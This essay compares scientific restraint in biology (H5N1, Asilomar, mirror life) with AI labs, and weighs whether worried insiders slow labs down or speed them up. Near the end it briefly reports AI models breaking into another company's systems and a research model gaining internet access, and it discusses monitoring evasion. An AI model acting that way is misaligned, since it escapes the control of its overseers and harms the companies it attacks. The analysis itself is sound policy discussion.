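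If the FBI was right about Ivins, a cleared scientist carried out the anthrax attack, and the government responded by clearing thousands more people. Suppose, for illustration, that one cleared person in 100,000 carries out an attack each year. The yearly chance of an attack would then be about 3% with 3,000 people cleared and about 14% with 15,000. The true rate is probably lower, because if an average of 10,000 people had clearance over twenty years, this made-up rate would have produced about two attacks, and none has come to light. But an attack with a germ that spreads from person to person, which anthrax doesn't, could kill far more than the five people who died in the anthrax attack.

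Background checks reduce this risk but don't remove it. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which runs the system, reports that the government refused access to 18 people in 2024. Ivins, however, had passed the army's checks.

### Bird flu that could spread between mammals

In 2011 two established flu researchers, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each reported making a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ordinary H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. A form that spread easily between people might cause a terrible pandemic.

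Fouchier and Kawaoka said their experiments would help people prepare for a pandemic. Some experts doubted that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and governments that believed them might have stopped preparing for it. The experiments showed that it could. Fouchier and Kawaoka also argued that health officials who knew which changes in the virus to watch for could spot them early in infected birds and begin making vaccines. Their best argument was that the virus was already evolving in millions of birds, without any safety precautions, so the danger would remain even if no one studied it.

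Concern about a pandemic seems to have affected which experiments these men did, rather than which field they joined. Both had studied flu for years, and the American government helped pay for the work because it shared their concern. Their argument resembles Anthropic's case for working on frontier models.

Critics replied that an accident could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that publication might help an attacker. They also doubted the benefits. Officials test only a tiny share of the world's birds, so they could easily miss a dangerous strain even if they knew what to look for, and vaccine makers can prepare for H5N1 without a more contagious version of it.

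The main dispute was over the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that such an accident would happen at his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the general record of infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier adjusted for his own laboratory's extra precautions.

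Fouchier knew his laboratory better than his critics did, but his estimate, which was longer than the age of the universe, did not allow for errors nobody had thought of. The founders of AI labs also rely on their own estimates of how careful they are. Outsiders cannot check either kind of estimate very well, though biologists at least have decades of recorded accidents to argue about.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to stop this line of work for 60 days to give governments and the public time to discuss it. They did not intend to abandon the work. The pause lasted about a year, and journals published both studies during it. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the pause ended a month before the American government published new rules for reviewing such research.

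### From review to prohibition

American policy on this research has changed repeatedly since then. In 2014, after a series of accidents at its own laboratories, the government suspended funding for experiments that might make flu and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in 2017 and began reviewing proposals for such experiments case by case, but only a handful reached the reviewers.

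The Covid-19 pandemic revived the argument, partly because the United States had helped fund work on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the disease first appeared. New rules issued in May 2024 covered more experiments than before but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

Those rules never took effect. Universities were due to start following them on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. (Gain-of-function research gives a germ new or stronger abilities.) The officials missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised on the drafts and wanted strict limits, told *Reason*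 (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

In the meantime, the government suspended 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could make a biological agent more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat, among other outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society. An independent panel must review projects that might come close to this definition. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and face a ban of up to five years on new ones.

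The ban has large gaps. It doesn't prohibit privately funded work, although universities that receive federal grants must report such work to the government. Designing a new organism purely on a computer also remains legal. A company that didn't receive or want federal money could ignore most of the policy.

People on both sides of the argument dislike the policy's wording. Lipsitch, who has called for tighter control for years, said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research altogether.

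The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) argues that ending this research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). This argument is strong for the tuberculosis projects but weaker for the few experiments that might create a new pandemic virus, because no training can eliminate human error and people who never agreed to the risk would share the consequences.

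Detailed instructions for applying the policy were due in mid-November 2026. The suspended projects must wait for those instructions and for the review panel.

### Asilomar, 1975

The best-known case of scientific restraint in biology began when researchers became worried about their own work. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, put off an experiment that would have moved genes from an animal virus into bacteria, after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone some kinds of genetic engineering. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could safely resume.

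They agreed on a scale of precautions, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health turned this into official guidelines in June 1976. As scientists gained experience, they found that the risks were smaller than many had feared, and the government relaxed the rules. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 request and later decided that the alarm had been a mistake.

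The meeting was less high-minded than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos, quoted in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Self-interest helped to produce restraint, since according to Campos, the scientists started writing guidelines only after lawyers mentioned who would be liable for a leak.

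Berg and his colleagues had entered the field out of curiosity and became concerned afterwards, so Asilomar is not a case of fear drawing people in. They also sacrificed little, since they gave up only some experiments for a year or two and continued working in the field. Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, started only in 1976, so hardly anyone at the meeting had much money at stake. The guidelines have lasted almost fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biological hazards.

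### The warning against mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides by scientists who want to prevent its creation, estimates that making one might become possible in 10 to 30 years.

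In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and they chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes. That year the foundation awarded $3 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the grant.

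Their motives were scientific and medical. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass recall hoping that mirror cells would help them study life without contamination and produce drugs that the body would not break down. In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), the chemist Jack Szostak gave "it's a challenge" as another reason.

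Kevin Esvelt, a biologist outside this group, raised the alarm. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy began paying him to study biological risks, including mirror life. He came to fear that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections, because immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. In February 2022 he explained this over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one.

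Relman, Szostak, Adamala and others then spent months trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass heard the argument in early 2024, when Relman and a scientist from Open Philanthropy visited him. He told Ornes that he felt ill as he realised where twenty years of his work might lead. No immunologist or infectious-disease specialist had attended the 2019 meeting, which helps to explain why the thirty people there missed the problem.

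In December 2024, Adamala, Glass and dozens of other scientists warned in the journal Science, alongside a 299-page technical report, that nobody should create mirror life unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life themselves, and that they don't believe anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

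The warning has had quick results. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders said they would not pay for work leading to a mirror microbe. The American policy of July 2026 added mirror organisms to its list of banned research. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge the government to start work on laws and treaties now, because they take years, and not to rely heavily on defending against an outbreak.

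Some scientists think the fear is excessive. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, who builds mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science and that a broad halt could prevent the development of useful drugs. Critics also point out that the immune system already recognises some molecules in both normal and mirror forms. Nobody can settle the question directly without making the organism, which the scientists who issued the warning want to prevent.

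The dispute now concerns where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly easy. Zhu wants to build them because they might produce medicines more cheaply. *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025) argues that managing such intermediate steps needs a more nuanced debate than a call for a ban allows.

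Adamala and Glass gave up work on mirror cells but not on synthetic cells in general. That field is advancing quickly, as Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports. Anyone who learns to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts also learns much of what they would need to build a mirror one. So far the scientists have given up something nobody could do, and holding back will be harder if mirror cells become easy to build.

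### Why it was easier for biologists to stop

The mirror-life case fits poorly with the idea that worry about a technology leads people to build it. The scientists started the work because they were curious and had a grant, and they stopped because they became worried. Open Philanthropy was involved in both this case and the rise of the AI labs, and its staff reasoned about catastrophe in much the same way in both. Its funding helped persuade scientists to stop working on mirror life, but some of its AI funding went to OpenAI, which was building the technology.

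Money explains part of the difference. The 2019 grant for mirror cells was $3 million, less than half of what Anthropic now earns per employee each year. Adamala and Glass say that very few laboratories wanted to make mirror life, and nobody owned shares that would fall in value if the work ended. An AI researcher who concludes that their own work should end may have to give up a great deal of money.

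Governments also have more power over biology than over AI because they fund so much of it. One presidential order halted 40 projects. No agency could stop a frontier lab by withholding grants, since the labs get their money from customers and investors. Biologists who handle dangerous germs also need registered laboratories and background checks, so a worried colleague has an official to complain to and a rule to cite. Nobody needs comparable clearance to train a large AI model in the United States.

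The people who stopped work on mirror life could also keep their careers and most of the benefits they had hoped for. Chemists can already make small mirror molecules for use as drugs without a mirror organism. At a frontier lab, by contrast, the more capable model is both the product and the hazard. Those who want to halt the race reply that AI's benefits can also be separated from its dangers, since companies could keep selling today's models without trying to build superhuman ones. That is possible in principle, but competition makes it hard for any lab to do alone.

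Much also depends on whether the danger would exist if the worried people did nothing. Bird flu evolves whether or not Fouchier studies it, and hostile governments have made biological weapons, so researchers in those fields can say they are preparing for a threat they didn't create. Mirror bacteria don't exist in nature, and no rival is known to be making them, so the safest defence is for nobody to make them. AI doesn't exist in nature either, but the labs treat it like bird flu, as something that will arrive whether or not they build it.

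## The argument that worried insiders restrain labs

If AI is coming whoever builds it, a person who fears it might do more good inside a frontier lab than outside. Many worried staff defend their jobs this way. Set out in full, the defence has five premises:

1. Companies will build frontier AI whether or not worried people help.
2. If a worried person turns down a job, or a worried company gives up its place in the market, someone less careful will take it.
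3. Insiders have influence, information or access that outsiders lack.
4. They keep their judgement while they work there.
5. They use their position to hold the lab back when it counts.

The argument's best proponents rely on different parts of it. In its 2023 essay on AI safety, Anthropic relied mostly on access to frontier systems, warning that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review updated in 2024, argues for particular jobs rather than for the companies. It recommends safety research, information security and some policy work, because people in those jobs can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It advises readers to avoid most other lab jobs, from capabilities research to sales, unless they trust the company's leaders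 a great deal.

Joe Carlsmith gave a candid version of this argument when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and said no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He joined because he thought his work on Claude's character could help and that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He added that he might be right to work there even if the company does more harm than good, as long as his own work helps.

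One reader, Greg Colbourn, replied that the essay read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic. But someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone can consistently join a lab if they expect their work to lower that chance to 19.99%. Nobody can measure a difference that small, though, or even be sure that the work isn't raising the risk.

### Whether AI would arrive anyway

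The premise that others will build frontier AI is now plainly true for any one lab deciding alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep building it. The premise is much less clearly true for all the labs together, since they are the ones building frontier AI.

Carlsmith accepts this. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines, don't justify the present risk, and that the only workable excuse for trying to build it is that somebody else will otherwise. He also thinks governments and companies could in principle solve the problem by making sure nobody builds superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely.

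An opponent might say that each lab should therefore act as it wants all of them to act, and stop. Carlsmith answers that some competitors would continue whatever the others did, so one lab's restraint wouldn't make them stop. That is a fair reason not to shut down alone, but not a reason to resist a rule that binds everyone. A company that builds AI only because others will should want enforceable limits on all of them, so its support for such limits is a good test of whether it means what it says.

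### How replaceable one worker is

People who take lab jobs often say that someone else would have done the work anyway. Their replaceability is the extent to which that is true, and one can calculate it exactly in a simple case.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana can do 100 units of capabilities research a year and has an offer from a frontier lab. If she declines, she will work outside the field and the lab will hire Ben, who can do 90. If she accepts, the lab gains only 10 units, so she seems to be 90% replaceable. But Ben still needs a job and applies to a rival lab, so the effect on frontier research also depends on what happens there.

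| What happens to Ben | Change at Ana's lab | Change at the rival | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival turns him down and he leaves the field | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| The rival hires him instead of Carl, who can do 80 and leaves the field | +10 | +10 | +20 |
| The rival creates an extra job for him | +10 | +90 | +100 |

The total is always

change in frontier research = *a* − *z*

where *a* is the recruit's output and *z* is the output of whoever finally ends up outside the frontier labs because of the recruit. If nobody does, *z* is zero. Everyone in between cancels out, however long the chain of displaced candidates.

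If labs would hire every good researcher they could find, Ana isn't replaceable at all, even though Ben is nearly as good. 80,000 Hours thinks the labs' high salaries and fast hiring point to a serious shortage of talent. If the rival is equally likely to create a job for Ben or to hire him instead of Carl, Ana adds 60 units on average, six times her own lab's gain. The figure would be lower if the labs were shorter of computing power than of people, because an extra researcher would then take chips from colleagues.

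For these reasons, 80,000 Hours gives the replaceability excuse little weight. It adds that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which makes taking the job worse if the work is harmful. It also sees a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would have done it.

An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours defends capabilities jobs differently. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so the expert reasons that one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to the field, and that a worried person who learns the skills might later lead important safety work. This argument is better than the replaceability excuse because the expert admits that the recruit adds something. But the expert is comparing an average researcher's harm with an unusually successful person's benefit. Someone good enough to lead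 a new area of safety research would probably also have done more than a six-thousandth of the capabilities work.

The same arithmetic applies to caution. Suppose Ana would object to a dangerous shortcut 30% of the time, Ben 20% and Carl 5%. If Ana takes the job Ben would have had, and Ben takes Carl's place at the rival, the chance of an objection rises by 10 points at her lab and by 15 at the rival. Whether the added caution outweighs 20 extra units of capabilities research depends on how dangerous that research is. The tradeoff is more favorable on a safety team, because the job mostly produces caution.

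### How replaceable a company is

If a company closed, its customers, researchers and computing power would go to different places, so no single successor would take over all its work. Anthropic's customers would mostly buy from its rivals, so its market share is highly replaceable. Its research is less replaceable, because some of its researchers would leave frontier AI altogether.

Researchers who moved to rival labs would still be cautious. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 researchers, half of them worried, and its rivals have 4,000, of whom 30% are worried. If the lab closes and 600 of its researchers, including 300 worried ones, join the rivals, the worried share there rises only from 30% to about 33%.

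If restraint requires control of a company, it is better for worried people to make up half the staff of one lab than an extra three percentage points of the staff at every other lab. If it takes only a few respected people who will object, spreading them out is better. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines today's industry without Anthropic, but he warns that anyone imagining this has to consider what all its staff would be doing instead. He also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the AI safety community's talent, and admits that he is adding to the problem.

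Whether someone less careful would take Anthropic's place depends on how careful its rivals are. 80,000 Hours in 2024 cited AI Lab Watch, a site that scored companies on how well they guarded against extreme risks. The site ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, DeepMind third, and Meta and Microsoft far behind. Those scores are more than two years old, and they don't measure how careful OpenAI would have been if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

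### What insiders can do

Insiders' best-supported advantage is access. 80,000 Hours lists stronger models, more computing power, better equipment for experiments, and colleagues who know how the systems work. A safety researcher who finds a way to detect when a model is lying can publish it, and then every lab can use it. But insiders have this advantage partly because labs choose who may study their unreleased models. Labs could give outsiders more access, and Anthropic has let some evaluators work inside the company.

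80,000 Hours suggests that an employee can become part of a company's "conscience", but says this shouldn't be a big reason to take a job, since complaints often achieve nothing and can backfire. It adds that colleagues listen more to criticism from a high performer. On a capabilities team, this means a worried employee has to be good at making models more powerful before anyone will take much notice of their objections.

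In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, 11 experts discuss whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. One would generally favour taking a job to lobby inside the company if it was very senior, and oppose it if it was junior. Another thinks the harm of speeding up AI completely outweighs any influence a worried researcher might have on colleagues. A third would tell students not to worry, because hardly any of their projects end up mattering.

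### Keeping one's judgement

Proponents of the argument acknowledge that pay and admired colleagues can weaken an employee's doubts. One of the anonymous experts wouldn't be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to build skills, made friends there, and came to believe the danger was overblown without hearing any argument that would have persuaded them before they joined. 80,000 Hours advises readers to keep friends outside the company, save enough money to be able to leave, and keep asking themselves whether they still could.

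Carlsmith took precautions of this kind. He had published his main views before he joined, and he meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and could tolerate a fall in Anthropic's shares. He also negotiated the right to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his work there. If he lost that freedom in practice, he would consider it a strong reason to resign.

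These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the employee's ability to notice when something has gone wrong, which is itself at risk. It would help if employees wrote down in advance what would make them leave and showed the list to a friend outside the company. A company could do the same. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone, and another reader, Michael Dickens, asked him what conditions would justify that.

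A worried recruit who keeps their judgement may still never be in a position to use it. Suppose they have a 10% chance of rising to a post where they could stop a dangerous decision, a 70% chance of still seeing the danger clearly by then, and a 50% chance of acting on it. The chance of all three is 3.5%. That could still make joining worthwhile if the decision might kill everyone, but any capabilities research they do on the way up gets done whether or not they ever stop such a decision.

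### OpenAI's board, November 2023

An accident, a new law or bad publicity can make a company hold back even if none of its staff fear extinction. Worried insiders deserve credit for a company's restraint only if a company without them would have held back less in the same situation.

OpenAI's non-profit board had the most formal power over the lab, including the power to dismiss its chief executive. On 16 November 2023 it voted to dismiss Sam Altman, but it lost the dispute that followed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors had been surprised to learn that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, worth $175 million. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told some of them that she doubted his leadership. She and two directors, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, had begun to document his actions.

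The directors wouldn't tell the staff much about their reasons. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter by the following Monday evening. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who were holding out resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it, and so did Murati. Within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone.

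Altman's firing is only partly a test of whether worried insiders restrain labs, because the directors accused him of dishonesty and named no particular danger. If they did act out of concern about AI risk, the result was nearly the opposite of what they wanted. 80,000 Hours concludes that the episode casts doubt on whether OpenAI's leaders or its structure would reliably put safety first.

The 97% of staff who signed the letter may have included people worried about AI risk. Staff had shares that would lose value if the company collapsed, and a worried employee who had heard no good reason for the dismissal could sign in good conscience. The letter shows how much power staff have when they act together. A few hundred people overturned the decision of a board with full legal authority, because the company was worth little without them. Worried employees could in principle stop a dangerous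 training run by threatening to leave, but they would have to be a majority, or nearly irreplaceable. The staff in 2023 also had job offers from Microsoft, but an offer from a rival lab would be less useful to a group that refused to build dangerous models.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only if it could meet safety standards. It made that commitment in September, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model passed a set threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause if it couldn't do that in time.

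To comply with the policy, Anthropic built filters that check users' questions and the model's answers for material about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it put the stricter safeguards into force. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have now adopted such frameworks, and that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

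The best evidence that a worried company can make others more careful is that one published rules for its own behaviour before any law required them. Outsiders share the credit, since the evaluation group now called METR helped develop the idea. An unworried company might well have eventually built filters against weapons for fear of lawsuits, but it is much less likely to have published rules like these before it had to.

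On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the promise to pause. The company now commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and lists stronger ones only as recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such studies finish. Governments had done little, and some of the safeguards needed for later models were probably beyond any single company. RAND had judged that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

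Williams and Freund add a less obvious reason. A company that must pause when its model reaches a danger threshold has an incentive to decide that the model hasn't reached it. The promise to pause could therefore have made Anthropic less honest about the danger.

Anthropic had been weakening the promise for some time. The first version allowed the company to relax its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. From the second version on, it could relax them if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a real pause unlikely. They disliked the third version at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

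Others were harsher. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and commenters debated his remark under Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz himself thought that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

Holden Karnofsky, a worried insider, led the work on the new version of the policy. He is the former head of Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He used his influence to remove the company's strongest promise of restraint. He may have been right that the promise did more harm than good, but the case shows that putting worried people in charge doesn't guarantee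 that a lab will bind itself, because they may conclude that staying in the race is safest.

The safeguards Anthropic kept had, by its own account, come at a reasonable cost, but keeping the one it gave up could have made the company fall behind the frontier. Carlsmith had warned of this three months earlier, in a footnote saying he was wary of any argument for Anthropic that relied on it doing good at a crippling cost to its business.

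### Models held back from the public

Anthropic chose not to release its first Claude model in 2022, and so gave up a chance to launch before ChatGPT. Readers who discussed Anthropic's essay online agreed that this took restraint, but some doubted that it slowed anyone down. One had heard that news of Claude reached OpenAI, and thought there was about a 30% chance that ChatGPT existed largely because someone there had been impressed by Claude. Another replied that OpenAI was still the company that chose to release ChatGPT. That makes OpenAI to blame for the release, but it doesn't show whether holding Claude back achieved anything.

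The restraint also didn't become a rule, and even sincere restraint by insiders can end once competitors catch up. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic argues that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company wouldn't push the frontier, then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that did. Carlsmith hadn't studied the dispute closely, but he thought the early caution was genuine and that Anthropic later let it lapse.

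In April 2026 Anthropic released a much stronger model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Many of them maintain software that others depend on, and early access let them look for and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while. But the danger was hacking, which a company with no fear of extinction would also have wanted to avoid. If customers had used the model to break into banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and furious governments. A shortage of computing power would also have made a wide release difficult.

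### The quarrel over military use

Anthropic suffered a more obvious setback in February 2026, when the American defence department insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei refused to drop two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same limits. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

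OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. It said its contract protected the same principles, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after critics objected. The letter did not produce a joint refusal, but it and the public criticism may have helped improve the terms.

Anthropic's leaders had accepted a serious cost to keep limits they believed in. The contract was worth up to $200 million, little compared with the company's revenue, but the supply-chain label threatened its business with every firm that sells to the military. The refusal also won public sympathy, which probably recovered some of the loss. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes resist pressure, but the limits concerned surveillance and weapons rather than extinction, and keeping them didn't require Anthropic to slow down work on its next model.

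### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It gave those dates in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said it now trains frontier models with no live connection to the internet.

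*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as saying that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". That is the company's own estimate, but eleven days without frontier training must have been expensive.

The incident that set off this pause explains most of it. Two of OpenAI's models had already broken into another company's systems in July, so even managers unconcerned about extinction would have wanted to know how a third had got online. Publicity may also have contributed, since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn enormous attention to the labs twelve days earlier. Worried staff could still have made a difference by reporting the problem quickly, or by arguing for a complete stop when others would have fixed the fault and carried on. Internal messages from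 those days might show whether they did.

### Talking about a speed limit

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the company was acting in advance, not responding to a particular security failure (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

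This case fits the restraint argument best. No law required the delay, Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and Amodei's stated reason was fear that AI systems would soon build better ones without human involvement. Nine months earlier, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had reported that he and Demis Hassabis thought no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Amodei has now slowed his own company a little, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have needed anyway. Improving security before an expensive training run also protects the company's property.

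On the same day, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI and that there should be limits on how far it surpasses people. They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

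OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested how to set such limits. After pretraining, engineers can measure a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen. They call this error the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's figures although competitors would learn from them where the company stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

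Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three problems with relying on loss. First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first (凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives these figures). Second, a lab could deliberately make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended.

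Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), an outside group, reached a similar verdict in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They concluded that such a limit would be good but that other ways of slowing AI would be better. They also thought labs could cheat, since it must be possible to build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and such a model would stay within the limit because it would predict ordinary text badly.

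Kaplan's objections are sound, but a company that wanted to avoid a limit could raise the same ones. His counter-proposal makes that motive less likely, because it would add checks. He would also track how capable models are once all their training is finished, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. So far the exchange has produced information and proposals, but neither lab has named a level at which it will stop.

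Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can't check the figures or compare them across labs. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays calls for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the labs. Without such evaluators, enforcing a limit would depend on employees willing to report their own company for breaking it.

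## The argument that worried insiders speed AI up

People who fear AI may be speeding it up even as they argue for slowing it down. They can start labs that add to the competition, do research that makes models stronger or easier to sell, convince investors and governments that AI will be immensely powerful, and improve a company's reputation. Critics think this harm outweighs whatever restraint worried insiders have achieved.

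The critics object to speed because safety research takes time. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, pointed out that no lab had a solution to alignment and that "the faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time" (quoted in OODA Loop's *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a solution is so far off that almost any work that brings superhuman AI closer does harm, however good the motive.

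### One more competitor

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

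A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

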